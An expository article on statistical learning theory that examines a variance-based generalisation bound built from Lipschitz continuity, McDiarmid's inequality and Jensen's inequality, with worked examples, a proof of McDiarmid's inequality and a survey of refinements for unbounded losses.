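# How the variance of the loss enters generalisation bounds: the Lipschitz, McDiarmid and Jensen derivation and its limits

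## Empirical loss, expected loss and the different variances involved

A generalisation bound is an inequality that limits how far a classifier's average loss on a finite sample can be from its average loss on new data. A spam filter that misfiles 1% of 10,000 test messages will probably misfile a similar share of next month's messages, and a generalisation bound quantifies how close the two shares are likely to be. Many standard bounds depend only on the sample size and the largest possible loss on one example. Others also use the variance of the loss, because the sample average tends to be closer to its expected value when individual losses vary less.

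*Ranked Set Sampling-Based Multilayer Perceptron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives a variance-based bound in three short steps, using Lipschitz continuity (a limit on how steeply the loss can change), McDiarmid's inequality (a limit on random deviations) and Jensen's inequality (a comparison between two averages). The paper uses "variance" for several different quantities, and the derivation is hard to judge without distinguishing them.

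### Examples, scores and losses

An example is a pair (x, y) of an input x, such as the text of a message, and its correct label y, which here is either +1 or −1. The theory assumes that all examples, both in the sample and in new data, are drawn independently from one fixed but unknown probability distribution. This assumption can fail badly, and the bounds then guarantee nothing. Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the case of a language model that learns from The Wall Street Journal and is then applied to Twitter.

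A classifier f assigns each input x a real-valued score f(x) and predicts +1 or −1 according to the sign of the score. The score bound B is the largest absolute value the score can take. The margin y·f(x), where y is the true label, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong.

A loss function assigns a penalty to each prediction. The 0-1 loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. In Seldin's fire alarm example, the loss is 3,000,000 kroner for a missed fire and 2,000 for a false alarm. The range M is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss, which is 1 for the 0-1 loss and 3,000,000 for the fire alarm.

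The 0-1 loss jumps at margin zero and is flat everywhere else, so it gives gradient-based training no direction. Training algorithms therefore usually minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth or convex function of the margin that replaces the 0-1 error. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) gives the formulas for the three common surrogates, with z for the margin. The last column below is the range M when no score exceeds 2 in absolute value.

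| Loss | Formula | z = 2 | z = 0.5 | z = −2 | Range M for B = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if z ≤ 0, else 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hinge | max(1 − z, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.127 | 0.474 | 2.127 | 2 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 0.135 | 0.607 | 7.389 | 7.25 |

The surrogate losses are positive even for a correct prediction if the margin is small. Their ranges also grow differently with the score bound B. The logistic range is exactly B, and the hinge range is 1 + B once B is at least 1. The exponential range is e^B − e^(−B), which is about 22,026 at B = 10. These differences carry over to any bound that contains M.

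A small surrogate loss can also guarantee a small error rate. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) points out that if a surrogate is at least as large as the 0-1 loss at every margin, its average is at least as large as the error rate. The hinge and exponential losses satisfy this condition. The logistic loss with a natural logarithm narrowly fails it, because it equals 0.693 at margin zero and stays below 1 until the margin falls to about −0.54. Dividing the loss by ln 2 fixes this.

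### Expected loss, empirical loss and the gap

The expected loss R(f), also called the risk, is the average loss of f over the whole distribution. The empirical loss R̂(f) is its average over a sample of n examples:

R̂(f) = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)/n,

where ℓᵢ is the loss of f on example i. Anyone with the sample can compute R̂(f), but R(f) is what matters for new data, and nobody observes it. The gap is the absolute difference |R̂(f) − R(f)|. Usage varies on this point. *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), for instance, uses "generalization gap" for the signed difference, expected minus empirical loss, of the classifier that a learning algorithm puts out.

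A classifier is fixed if it was chosen before the sample was seen, and trained if it was chosen using the sample. The distinction matters for the one-nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example. Seldin observes that its empirical loss on its training sample is always zero, while its expected loss usually is not.

For a fixed classifier, each ℓᵢ has expected value R(f), so their average, the empirical loss, is an unbiased estimate of R(f). Unbiasedness alone is a weak guarantee, because the loss on a single example is also an unbiased estimate, and under the 0-1 loss it is always 0 or 1.

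Generalisation bounds therefore hold with a stated probability. Typically, the gap is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, so the confidence parameter δ limits the probability that the bound fails. For a fixed f, the expected loss R(f) is a fixed number, and only the sample is random. If 1,000 laboratories each drew their own sample and applied a bound with δ = 0.05 to the same fixed classifier, the bound would be wrong in at most 50 of them on average. Seldin stresses this point because bounds are usually written with R(f) alone on the left, which makes it look as if the probability concerned R(f).

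The numerical example used throughout is a fixed classifier with a true error rate of 1%, evaluated with the 0-1 loss, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The classifier makes 100 errors on an average sample. By a normal approximation, about 95% of samples have between 81 and 119 errors, so the gap is usually below 0.002. Any bound for this case can be compared with that figure.

### Four quantities that go by the name of variance

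The per-example variance σ²(f) measures how much the loss of one classifier differs from one random example to the next. It is the expected value of (ℓ − R(f))², with f held still. Under the 0-1 loss, ℓ is 1 with probability R(f) and 0 otherwise, and the formula reduces to

σ²(f) = R(f)·(1 − R(f)).

In the running example this is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, so the standard deviation σ is about 0.0995.

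The variance of the empirical loss concerns the whole average R̂(f), and how much it differs from one random sample of n examples to the next. For a fixed classifier and independent examples it equals σ²(f)/n. To see why, write the deviation of the sum ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ from its mean as a sum of n separate deviations ℓᵢ − R(f), and square it. The square contains n terms of the form (ℓᵢ − R(f))², each with expected value σ²(f), and cross terms (ℓᵢ − R(f))(ℓⱼ − R(f)). Independence makes the expected value of each cross term the product of two expected values, and both of these are zero. The sum therefore has variance nσ²(f). Dividing a quantity by n divides its variance by n², which leaves

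Var(R̂(f)) = nσ²(f)/n² = σ²(f)/n.

In the running example the standard deviation of the empirical loss is σ/√n = 0.0995/100, or about 0.001. That is 10 errors in 10,000.

The argument depends on independence. The lecture notes *Finite Hypothesis Classes* (Dekel and Andrew, 2011) take the extreme case in which all n examples are copies of one another. The average then has variance σ², however large n is. Milder duplication occurs in real data. If every message in a file of 10,000 appears exactly twice, the cross terms within each pair remain, and the variance is 2σ²/n, the same as for 5,000 distinct messages.

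The variance of the empirical loss does not generally equal σ²(f)/n when f was learnt from the same n examples, although Li and colleagues remark that it does. For example, the one-nearest-neighbour rule has zero empirical loss on every training sample, so the variance of that loss is zero, but σ²(f)/n is positive because the rule's loss on new examples still varies.

Since σ²(f) depends on the unknown distribution, a bound that is to be computed from data needs an estimate of it. The sample variance V_n(f) is that estimate. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, write it in terms of pairs of observed losses:

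V_n(f) = (1/(n(n − 1))) · Σ (ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)², summed over all pairs i < j.

The squared difference between two independent losses has expected value 2σ²(f), and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected value of V_n(f) is σ²(f) for a fixed classifier. With the 0-1 loss, only pairs with one error and one correct prediction contribute. A sample with 100 errors in 10,000 has 100 × 9,900 such pairs, which gives V_n = 0.009901. Another sample of the same size with 120 errors gives 0.01186. Despite its subscript, V_n estimates the variance of the loss on one example, and dividing it by n gives an estimate of the variance of the empirical loss.

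The remaining variance measures how much a model's prediction at a fixed input x changes from one training set to another. *Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) introduced bagging to reduce this variance. Bagging draws many bootstrap samples from one training set (samples of the same size, drawn with replacement), trains a model on each, and averages the predictions or takes a vote. In Breiman's classification example, the correct label at some input is 1 with probability 0.9, and the training procedure predicts label 1 on 60% of training sets. A single model is then right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, while a vote over many independently trained models would choose label 1 and be right with probability 0.9.

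Breiman used bagging, with 50 classification trees voting on each prediction, and cut the test error on a simulated waveform problem from 29.1% to 19.3%. On a diabetes data set, the error fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%, perhaps because it was already close to the lowest attainable. Bagging helps when small changes in the training set produce large changes in the model. It does little for stable procedures and can make them slightly worse.

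Prediction variance can be zero while loss variance is at its maximum. Suppose a classifier always answers +1 on data where half the labels are +1. Its predictions are the same whatever the training set, so its variance over training sets is zero and bagging cannot reduce it. Yet its per-example loss variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the highest possible for the 0-1 loss. The two variances do often decrease together. On the waveform problem, R(1 − R) falls from 0.206 to 0.156 as the error falls from 29.1% to 19.3%. But there the lower loss variance results from the better accuracy, so it cannot also explain that accuracy. Li and colleagues bound the gap by the standard deviation of the empirical loss and then turn to bagging as a classical way of reducing "model variance". This step needs an argument that reducing model variance also reduces the standard deviation of the empirical loss.

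### How large the variance can be

A loss with range M has a standard deviation of at most M/2. Suppose the loss lies between a and a + M, and let c = a + M/2 be the midpoint. The expected value of (ℓ − c)² is σ² + (R(f) − c)², which is at least σ². The loss is always within M/2 of c, so (ℓ − c)² is at most M²/4. Hence σ² ≤ M²/4 and σ ≤ M/2. Equality holds only when the loss takes each of its two extreme values with probability one half, as it does for the classifier that always answers +1.

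This worst case can be far from the truth. In the running example M/2 is 0.5 and σ is 0.0995, about a fifth of that. There is a general reason. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the product ℓ·(M − ℓ) is never negative, and taking its expected value gives

σ²(f) ≤ R(f)·(M − R(f)).

If a classifier has a small expected loss, its loss therefore also has a small variance. The 0-1 loss attains this limit. Seldin sets as an exercise the fact that, among all variables between 0 and 1 with a given mean, the one that takes only the values 0 and 1 has the largest variance.

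### Jensen's inequality and concentration inequalities

Jensen's inequality concerns convex functions, those whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. For a convex function g and a random quantity Z, it reads

g(E[Z]) ≤ E[g(Z)],

where E denotes the expected value. Let Z be 1 or 3 with equal probability, and let g be the square. The mean of Z is 2 and its square is 4, while the mean of the squares 1 and 9 is 5. The difference, 1, is the variance of Z. Taking square roots gives the form that the variance bound uses: the mean of a non-negative quantity, here 2, is at most the root of its mean square, here √5 ≈ 2.24. Breiman's case for averaging numerical predictions uses the same inequality. At any input, the mean squared error of models from different training sets exceeds the squared error of their average prediction by exactly the variance of the predictions.

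A concentration inequality limits the probability that a random quantity lands far from its expected value. Chebyshev's is among the simplest, and it needs only the variance. The squared gap of a fixed classifier has expected value σ²/n. If the gap reached ε with probability p, the squared gap would average at least pε², so p is at most σ²/(nε²). Setting this equal to δ, as Dekel and Andrew do, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ

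|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ σ/√(nδ).

For the running example, the right-hand side is 0.00445, a little over twice the 0.002 from the normal approximation. Chebyshev's inequality is weak when δ is small. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 multiplies its limit by 22, to about 0.1, which is ten times the error rate itself. Inequalities that use the range of the loss, such as Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's, replace 1/√δ with √ln(1/δ), so the same change in δ widens the limit by a factor of only 1.75.

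## Lipschitz losses and McDiarmid's inequality

Hoeffding's and McDiarmid's inequalities both rely on the fact that no single example can change an average of n losses by much. McDiarmid's is more general because it applies to any function of independent inputs, not only to averages. For each example, it requires a bound on how much the function can change when that example is replaced. Li and colleagues derive this bound for the empirical loss R̂(f) from the Lipschitz constant of the loss.

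### Swapping one example

Take a fixed classifier f whose scores never exceed B in absolute value, and a loss φ(z) that depends only on the margin z = y·f(x). The loss is Lipschitz with constant L if

|φ(u) − φ(v)| ≤ L·|u − v| for all margins u and v.

A straight line between any two points on the graph of an L-Lipschitz function is no steeper than L. The slope of the logistic loss is −1/(1 + e^z), which lies between −1 and 0, so its L is 1.

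Now swap the example (xᵢ, yᵢ) for another example (x′, y′). Since f is fixed, the other n − 1 losses stay the same, and the change in the empirical loss is

(1/n)·|φ(yᵢf(xᵢ)) − φ(y′f(x′))| ≤ (L/n)·|yᵢf(xᵢ) − y′f(x′)| ≤ (L/n)·(|f(xᵢ)| + |f(x′)|) ≤ 2LB/n.

The first inequality is the Lipschitz condition. The second holds because a label of +1 or −1 can change the sign of a score but not its size. With the logistic loss, B = 2 and n = 10,000, replacing one example changes R̂(f) by at most 0.0004.

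Li and colleagues reach the same limit, but their middle step omits the labels and bounds the change by (L/n)·|f(xᵢ) − f(x′)|. That step fails when the new example has the same text but a different label. Suppose a message with score 2 and label +1 is replaced by an identical message with label −1. The scores are equal, so the middle step would allow no change, but the margin goes from 2 to −2 and the logistic loss rises from 0.127 to 2.127. The final limit 2LB/n is still correct, because |f(xᵢ)| + |f(x′)| bounds the change in margin even when the label changes.

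For the argument to hold, the loss must also be a function of the margin, because a Lipschitz condition on the score alone is not enough. Consider a loss that is 5 for every example labelled −1 and 0 for every example labelled +1, whatever the score. Its Lipschitz constant in the score is 0, yet one swap can change it by 5. With a margin loss φ, a score of zero gives the same loss, φ(0), for both labels. Every other loss lies within LB of φ(0), so two losses differ by at most 2LB. A surrogate loss that weights a missed fire 1,500 times as heavily as a false alarm is not a function of the margin alone, so its range has to be worked out directly.

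### The range is at least as good as the Lipschitz constant

If the loss on one example goes from its smallest possible value to its largest, R̂(f) changes by exactly M/n, where M is the range of the loss. The derivation uses the Lipschitz argument only to show that M is at most 2LB, so the argument is unnecessary when M is known. It cannot be used for the 0-1 loss, because a function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant.

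For the common surrogates, the two quantities can lie far apart:

| Loss | L for scores up to B | 2LB | Range M | B = 2: 2LB and M | B = 10: 2LB and M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 2B | B | 4 and 2 | 20 and 10 |
| Hinge | 1 | 2B | 1 + B (for B ≥ 1) | 4 and 3 | 20 and 11 |
| Exponential | e^B | 2Be^B | e^B − e^(−B) | 29.6 and 7.25 | 440,529 and 22,026 |

The product 2LB is how much the loss would change if it had its steepest slope over the whole interval from −B to B. The hinge loss has a constant slope up to margin 1 and is flat beyond it, so its range equals 2LB when B is below 1. The logistic loss is steep for negative margins and almost flat for large positive ones, and its range is half of 2LB. The exponential loss has a slope of magnitude e^B only at margin −B, so for large B, 2LB is about 2B times its range.

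### Lipschitz in the score or in the weights

In this argument, L measures how fast the loss changes with the margin. Li and colleagues instead give L = C for the logistic loss, where C is the length of the longest input vector x, and L = C·e^(RC) for the exponential loss, where they define R as the largest score. These constants limit how much the loss on a fixed example changes when the weights change. For a linear score f(x) = w·x, where w is the vector of weights, the gradient of the loss with respect to w is the slope of φ times ±x, so for the logistic loss its length is at most C. For the exponential loss, its length is at most C·e^(RC) if R is the greatest length of w. The swap, however, changes the example and keeps the weights fixed.

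Confusing the two can make the limit much too large or too small. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels, with values between 0 and 1, is a vector of length at most 28. With B = 10, putting L = 28 into 2LB gives 560 for a logistic loss whose true range is 10. If the inputs instead have length at most 0.1 and the weight vector has length at most 100, scores still reach 10 and the range is still 10, but 2LB with L = 0.1 is only 2. A bound that uses this value could fail far more often than δ allows. Multiplying all inputs by 10 and dividing all weights by 10 also changes C tenfold, although every score and loss stays the same.

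### McDiarmid's inequality

Let g be a real-valued function of n independent inputs X₁, …, Xₙ. The bounded-difference condition requires that changing input i alone, with the others held fixed, never changes g by more than some constant cᵢ. Under this condition Colin McDiarmid proved in 1989 that, for every ε > 0,

P(g − E[g] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the form that generalisation bounds use. With probability at least 1 − δ,

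g ≤ E[g] + √((c₁² + … + cₙ²)·ln(1/δ)/2).

The inputs need not be numbers, and g need not be a sum. *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality* (Combes, 2015) lists the chromatic number of a random graph among the inequality's uses. This is the smallest number of colours needed to colour the points so that linked points always differ. Much of the inequality's appeal is that its condition is usually easy to check.

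If every cᵢ equals M/n, the sum of squares is M²/n, and the second term shrinks like 1/√n. All n inputs could move g in the same direction and change it by M, but the inequality shows that this is very rare when the inputs are independent.

### The proof

The standard proof reveals the examples one at a time and tracks how the expected value of g changes. Barik and Gupta (2025) write it out in full in *McDiarmid's Inequality & Applications*. Let Zₖ be the expected value of g given the first k examples, so Z₀ = E[g] and Zₙ = g. The deviation g − E[g] is then the sum of the steps Dₖ = Zₖ − Zₖ₋₁.

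In the running example, let g be the empirical error rate. Before we see the first example, the expected value of g is 0.01. If the first prediction is right, this expected value falls to 0.009999, and if it is wrong, it rises to 0.010099. So the first step is −0.000001 with probability 0.99 and +0.000099 with probability 0.01. Its mean is zero, and its two possible values are 0.0001 apart, which is M/n.

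Both properties hold in general. Each step has mean zero given the earlier examples, because Zₖ₋₁ is the average of Zₖ over all possible values of example k. A sequence whose steps have this property is called a martingale. Each step also lies in an interval of length at most cₖ. Suppose example k takes one of two values, with the same earlier examples. Because the examples are independent, the later ones have the same distribution in both cases, so the two averages over them can be paired term by term. The terms in each pair differ only in example k, and therefore by at most cₖ. Carnegie Mellon's *Details and Complements for Lecture 6* (2021) marks this as the part of the proof that needs independence. If the sample were n copies of a single example, the first step could be as large as M instead of M/n.

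The next ingredient is Hoeffding's lemma. If a random quantity Y has mean zero and lies in an interval of length c, then for every t

E[e^(tY)] ≤ e^(t²c²/8).

To prove it, let K(t) be the logarithm of the left-hand side. Then K(0) = 0, and K′(0) is the mean of Y, which is also zero. K″(t) is the variance of Y under a modified distribution, in which the probability of each value y is multiplied by a factor proportional to e^(ty). The modified distribution is supported on the same interval, so its variance is at most c²/4, by the same argument that limits σ² to M²/4. Taylor's theorem then gives K(t) = (t²/2)·K″(θ) for some θ between 0 and t, which is at most t²c²/8.

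The reason for working with exponentials is that they turn a sum of steps into a product. Markov's inequality, which limits the probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds a value by its mean divided by that value, gives for any t > 0

P(g − E[g] ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tε)·E[e^(t(D₁ + … + Dₙ))].

This device is known as Chernoff's method. Now hold the first n − 1 examples fixed and average over the last one. By Hoeffding's lemma, this average contributes a factor of at most e^(t²cₙ²/8). What remains is the same expression with one step fewer, and repeating the argument n times gives

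P(g − E[g] ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−tε + t²(c₁² + … + cₙ²)/8).

This holds for every positive t, so we can choose the t that minimises the exponent. That value is t = 4ε/(c₁² + … + cₙ²), which gives an exponent of −2ε²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²) and completes the proof.

A cruder version uses only the fact that each step lies between −cₖ and cₖ, an interval of length 2cₖ, which makes the exponent four times smaller. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) points out this gain of a factor of 4 over a direct use of the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, the general result for martingales with bounded steps. This gain halves the final limit. In *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) proved McDiarmid's inequality in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step, because they needed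 it to bound the largest gap in a whole class of functions.

### Applying the inequality to the gap

For the derivation by Li and colleagues, g is the gap |R̂(f) − R(f)|. A swap of one example changes R̂(f) by at most M/n. It leaves R(f) alone, because f is fixed. Taking the absolute value cannot enlarge a change, so the gap also changes by at most M/n. McDiarmid's inequality then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

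gap − E[gap] ≤ M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If f had been learnt from the sample, a swap could change f, and with it R(f) and all n losses, so this calculation would not apply. The statement is also not yet a usable bound, because it compares the gap with its unknown mean. Jensen's inequality bounds E[gap] in terms of the variance.

In the running example, M = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, so the right-hand side is √(2.996/20,000) = 0.0122, about six times the 0.002 that the normal approximation gives for the gap itself. For the logistic loss with B = 10 and the same n and δ, the limit is 0.245 with 2LB = 20 and 0.122 with the true range of 10. The larger limit is more than a third of 0.693, the logistic loss of a classifier that gives every input a score of zero. Since the limit shrinks like 1/√n, using 2LB instead of M here loosens the limit as much as discarding three quarters of the data. For the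 exponential loss with B = 10, the limits are 5,392 with 2LB and 270 with the true range, both too large to be useful when the loss at score zero is 1.

### Hoeffding's inequality as a special case

If g is the average of n independent quantities, and each lies in an interval of length M, then every cᵢ is M/n. McDiarmid's inequality becomes Hoeffding's inequality, which covers deviations in both directions:

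P(|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²/M²).

The factor 2 comes from applying the one-sided result to each tail. The proof for an average does not require a martingale. The terms are independent, so the mean of the exponential of their sum is the product of the means of their exponentials, and Hoeffding's lemma applies to each factor. Carnegie Mellon's *Concentration of Measure* gives this shorter proof.

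Hoeffding's inequality bounds the gap itself, without an E[gap] term. In the running example, it shows that the gap is at most √(ln(40)/20,000) = 0.0136 with probability 0.95. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses the variance, gave a tighter bound of 0.00445, but Hoeffding's is tighter when δ is below about 0.003.

### Where the inequality is loose

McDiarmid's inequality depends on the largest change that replacing each example could cause, but not on how often that change occurs. In the running example, swapping one random message for another changes the number of errors only if the classifier gets exactly one of the two wrong, which has probability 2 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 2%. The other 98% of swaps leave the empirical loss unchanged, but the inequality still uses the maximum change of 1/n for every example.

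The proof loses precision in Hoeffding's lemma, which replaces the variance of each step with the largest variance possible on its interval. In the running example, the true variance of a step is 0.0099/n², and the lemma uses 0.25/n², about 25 times as much. We cannot simply put the true variance into the lemma, because the second derivative K″(t) is the variance under the modified distribution, which gives errors extra weight and so has a larger variance than the original when errors are rare. Bernstein's inequality accounts for this increase and brings the variance into the confidence term.

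Kearns and Saul found a refinement in 1998 that uses the mean as well as the range. For a 0-1 loss with error rate p, it replaces the exponent −2nε² by −nε²/ψ(p), where

ψ(p) = (1 − 2p)/ln((1 − p)/p).

At p = 1/2, ψ has the limiting value 1/2, and the formula gives McDiarmid's exponent. At p = 0.01, ψ is 0.213 and the exponent is 2.3 times larger. *Distribution-Dependent Improvements of McDiarmid's Inequality via Rényi Divergence* (Esposito, Vandenbroucque and Gastpar, 2026) compares this refinement with McDiarmid's inequality, the Chernoff bound that uses the whole distribution, and the exact binomial probability. The comparison is for the event that a classifier with an error rate of 10% or 1% gets at least half of a sample wrong. The table below uses the paper's formulas for the running example and for the event of at least 10 errors in a sample of 20.

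| Method | What it uses | Limit on R̂(f) − R(f), n = 10,000, δ = 0.05 | Probability of 10 or more errors in 20, at an error rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | range | 0.0122 | at most 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Kearns–Saul | range and mean | 0.0080 | at most 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Chernoff | whole distribution | 0.0025 | at most 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Exact binomial | whole distribution | about 0.0017 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

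The looseness is moderate for common deviations and very large for rare ones. Esposito and colleagues also derive a new bound from Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. At both error rates, this bound falls between the Kearns–Saul and Chernoff figures. However, computing any row except McDiarmid's requires the true error rate, which is the unknown quantity that a generalisation bound is meant to limit.

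Without such knowledge there is little to gain. Kontorovich (2013), in *Concentration in unbounded metric spaces and algorithmic stability*, notes that nobody can improve the constants in McDiarmid's inequality for all distributions at once. For example, if a classifier always predicts +1 on evenly split labels, its loss has the largest possible variance, 1/4. For deviations of ordinary size, the normal approximation then has the exponent −nε²/(2 × 1/4) = −2nε², the same as McDiarmid's.

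McDiarmid's inequality is not optimal even under its own assumptions. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) frames the search for the best bound as an optimisation over all functions and distributions that satisfy the bounded-difference condition. With a single input and c₁ = 1, one can solve this by hand. In the worst case, g is ε above its mean with probability 1 − ε, and 1 − ε below its mean with probability ε. The largest possible probability that g exceeds its mean by at least ε is therefore 1 − ε. For ε = 0.5, this probability is 0.5, while McDiarmid's inequality gives a bound of 0.61.

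### Conditions that hold only with high probability

A large worst-case change can come from very rare examples. Suppose the score bound is 10, but only one message in a million has a score above 1 in absolute value. The range of the logistic loss is 10 over all messages and 1 over the ordinary ones. With probability 0.99, a sample of 10,000 contains none of the rare messages. Given this, its examples are still independent, and McDiarmid's inequality applies with M = 1. Except with probability 0.04, the empirical loss then exceeds its mean over ordinary messages by at most 0.0127. That mean is within 0.00001 of the expected loss. The total probability of failure is at most 0.05, and the limit is about a tenth of the 0.122 that the full range gives.

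This shortcut works because the exception concerns each example separately. Often it concerns a combination of examples instead, and then the examples are no longer independent once one knows that the exception did not occur. Combes proves a theorem for the general case. It assumes that the bounded-difference condition holds between any two samples in some set of good samples, and that a random sample lies outside this set with probability p. More precisely, two good samples that differ in several places may differ in g by at most the sum of the corresponding constants cᵢ. Outside the good set, g may behave in any way at all, and may even be unbounded. Let m be the mean of g over good samples and let s = c₁ + … + cₙ. Then for every ε of at least ps,

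P(g − m ≥ ε) ≤ p + exp(−2(ε − ps)²/(c₁² + … + cₙ²)).

If p is exponentially small in n, as in many applications, the exponent is practically McDiarmid's.

The theorem measures deviations from m instead of the ordinary mean E[g] because g may almost never be close to E[g]. Combes gives the example of n fair coin tosses, with g equal to 2ⁿ if every toss is tails and 0 otherwise. The mean of g is 1, but g is 0 in all but one of the 2ⁿ outcomes. On the good samples, g is always 0, so m is also 0.

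The proof builds a second function that equals g on every good sample and satisfies the bounded-difference condition everywhere. At a sample x, it is the minimum, over all good samples y, of g(y) plus the sum of the constants cᵢ for the positions where x and y differ. McDiarmid's inequality applies to this new function, which differs from g with probability at most p.

*On the method of typical bounded differences* (2012) gives a related result for functions whose changes are typically small but very large in the worst case. One example is the number of triangles in a random graph, where adding one link usually creates only a few triangles but can create almost as many as there are points. If a graph has m points and each pair is linked with probability p, McDiarmid's inequality already fails at p = m^(−1/3), while the typical version works down to about p = m^(−2/3). Unlike Combes's theorem,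 results of this kind depend on the worst-case change, and Combes shows with a small example that earlier inequalities for high-probability conditions become uninformative when that change is large enough.

### Unbounded losses

If scores are unbounded, the hinge, logistic and exponential losses have infinite range, and McDiarmid's inequality gives no useful bound. Extensions of the inequality replace the largest possible change in the function when one example is replaced with some measure of that change's distribution.

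Kontorovich assumes that g is Lipschitz in its inputs, so that changing one input changes g by at most the distance between the old and new values. For each input, take two independent draws, and give the distance between them a random sign. The assumption is that this signed distance is sub-Gaussian, which means that E[e^(tY)] ≤ e^(t²Δ²/2) for some Δ and every t. Its tails are then no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation Δ. Kontorovich calls the smallest such Δ the sub-Gaussian diameter, and proves that

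P(|g − E[g]| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−ε²/(2(Δ₁² + … + Δₙ²))).

The Lipschitz constant of the loss is redundant when the range is finite, but it is needed here because the scores have no bound. Suppose that the margins of a fixed classifier follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The difference between two independent margins has standard deviation √2, so Δ = √2. The logistic loss has L = 1, so changing one margin changes the empirical loss by at most 1/n times as much. The probability that the empirical loss deviates from the expected loss by more than ε is then at most 2·exp(−nε²/4). With n = 10,000, the two are within 0.038 of each other with probability at least 1 − δ = 0.95.

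The method loses a factor of 4 in the exponent compared with McDiarmid's inequality, because it uses Δ instead of the range. It can still give a much tighter bound when the inputs are bounded. In one of Kontorovich's examples, each input takes the values 1, −1, n and −n with probabilities proportional to e^(−x²). For n = 100, the values ±100 have a probability of about e^(−9,999), so they almost never occur, but they still determine the range that McDiarmid's inequality uses. With probability 0.95, McDiarmid's inequality places the average within 27 of its mean, and Kontorovich's places it within 0.39.

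Maurer and Pontil (2021), in *Some Hoeffding- and Bernstein-Type Concentration Inequalities*, relax the assumption further. They hold all inputs but one fixed and look at how g varies with the remaining input. It is enough that this variation is sub-exponential, a condition that allows heavier tails than the normal distribution, such as those of the exponential and Poisson distributions. To measure the tails of a quantity Y with mean zero, they take the largest value of (E|Y|^r)^(1/r)/r over all powers r ≥ 1. Call this number K for the deviation ℓ − R(f) of the loss on one example. For a fixed classifier their result then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

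R̂(f) − R(f) ≤ 2eK·(√(ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/n).

They also prove a version for sub-Gaussian variation, but recommend the sub-exponential one whenever n is larger than ln(1/δ), even if both apply. Since K depends on the distribution, the result can also give a smaller limit than McDiarmid's inequality on a bounded loss. In the running example, K is 0.079 and the limit is 0.0076, compared with 0.0122 from McDiarmid's inequality. For the classifier that always outputs +1 on evenly split labels, K is 0.5 and the limit is 0.048, about four times McDiarmid's. As with the Kearns–Saul refinement, the gain depends on knowing something about the distribution.

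The sub-exponential assumption still excludes plausible cases. If margins follow a normal distribution, the exponential loss e^(−z) has a log-normal distribution, whose tails are heavier than exponential. A single enormous loss can then lift the empirical loss far above the expected loss, and the probability of this can fall quite slowly with n. But losses are never negative, so no single example can pull the empirical loss far below the expected loss. A generalisation bound must limit this downward deviation, because it makes a classifier look better than it is.

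Eshima, Esposito and Paudice (2026), in *A One-Sided McDiarmid-Type Inequality for Heavy Tails via Reverse KL Tensorization*, prove a bound for this situation. They assume that g has an upper limit in each input when the other inputs stay fixed. They also assume that the distance from g to that limit has a finite moment of some order between 1 and 2, summed over the inputs. This allows g to have infinite variance. Applied to minus the empirical loss, with a finite second moment, the result is

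P(R(f) − R̂(f) ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−nε²/(2·E[ℓ²])),

which Aminian had already proved for averages. Take the exponential loss, with margins that are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The expected loss is 0.607 and E[ℓ²] is 1. With n = 10,000, the expected loss exceeds the empirical loss by at most 0.0245 with probability 0.95, although the loss has no upper limit at all.

The most recent extension, in Birrell's *A Generalized McDiarmid Inequality* (2026), covers functions in which the effect of one input depends on the value of another and has no upper limit. Birrell needs this for score-based generative models, which learn by removing artificial noise from training examples. Each example is paired with many random draws of noise, and the effect of each draw depends on the example. Birrell also observes that if one uses only a uniform limit on each example's effect, the original inequality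 has better constants than any of these extensions to unbounded differences. For a loss of known range M and an otherwise unknown distribution, M√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) therefore remains the term to use.

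## Jensen's inequality and the complete bound for a fixed classifier

McDiarmid's inequality shows that the gap rarely exceeds its own mean by much, but it gives no value for that mean. The last step of the derivation limits it with Jensen's inequality, applied to the square function with the gap as the random quantity. The square of the mean gap is then at most the mean of the squared gap, which for a fixed classifier is σ²(f)/n. Taking square roots gives

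E|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ √(E[(R̂(f) − R(f))²]) = σ(f)/√n.

### The complete bound and its assumptions

Adding this limit to the result of McDiarmid's inequality gives the Lipschitz–McDiarmid–Jensen bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|R̂(f) − R(f)| ≤ σ(f)/√n + M·√(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The confidence parameter δ comes entirely from McDiarmid's inequality. Jensen's inequality compares two averages over all possible samples, so it holds regardless of which sample is drawn. In the running example, the two terms are 0.0010 and 0.0122, and the bound is 0.0132.

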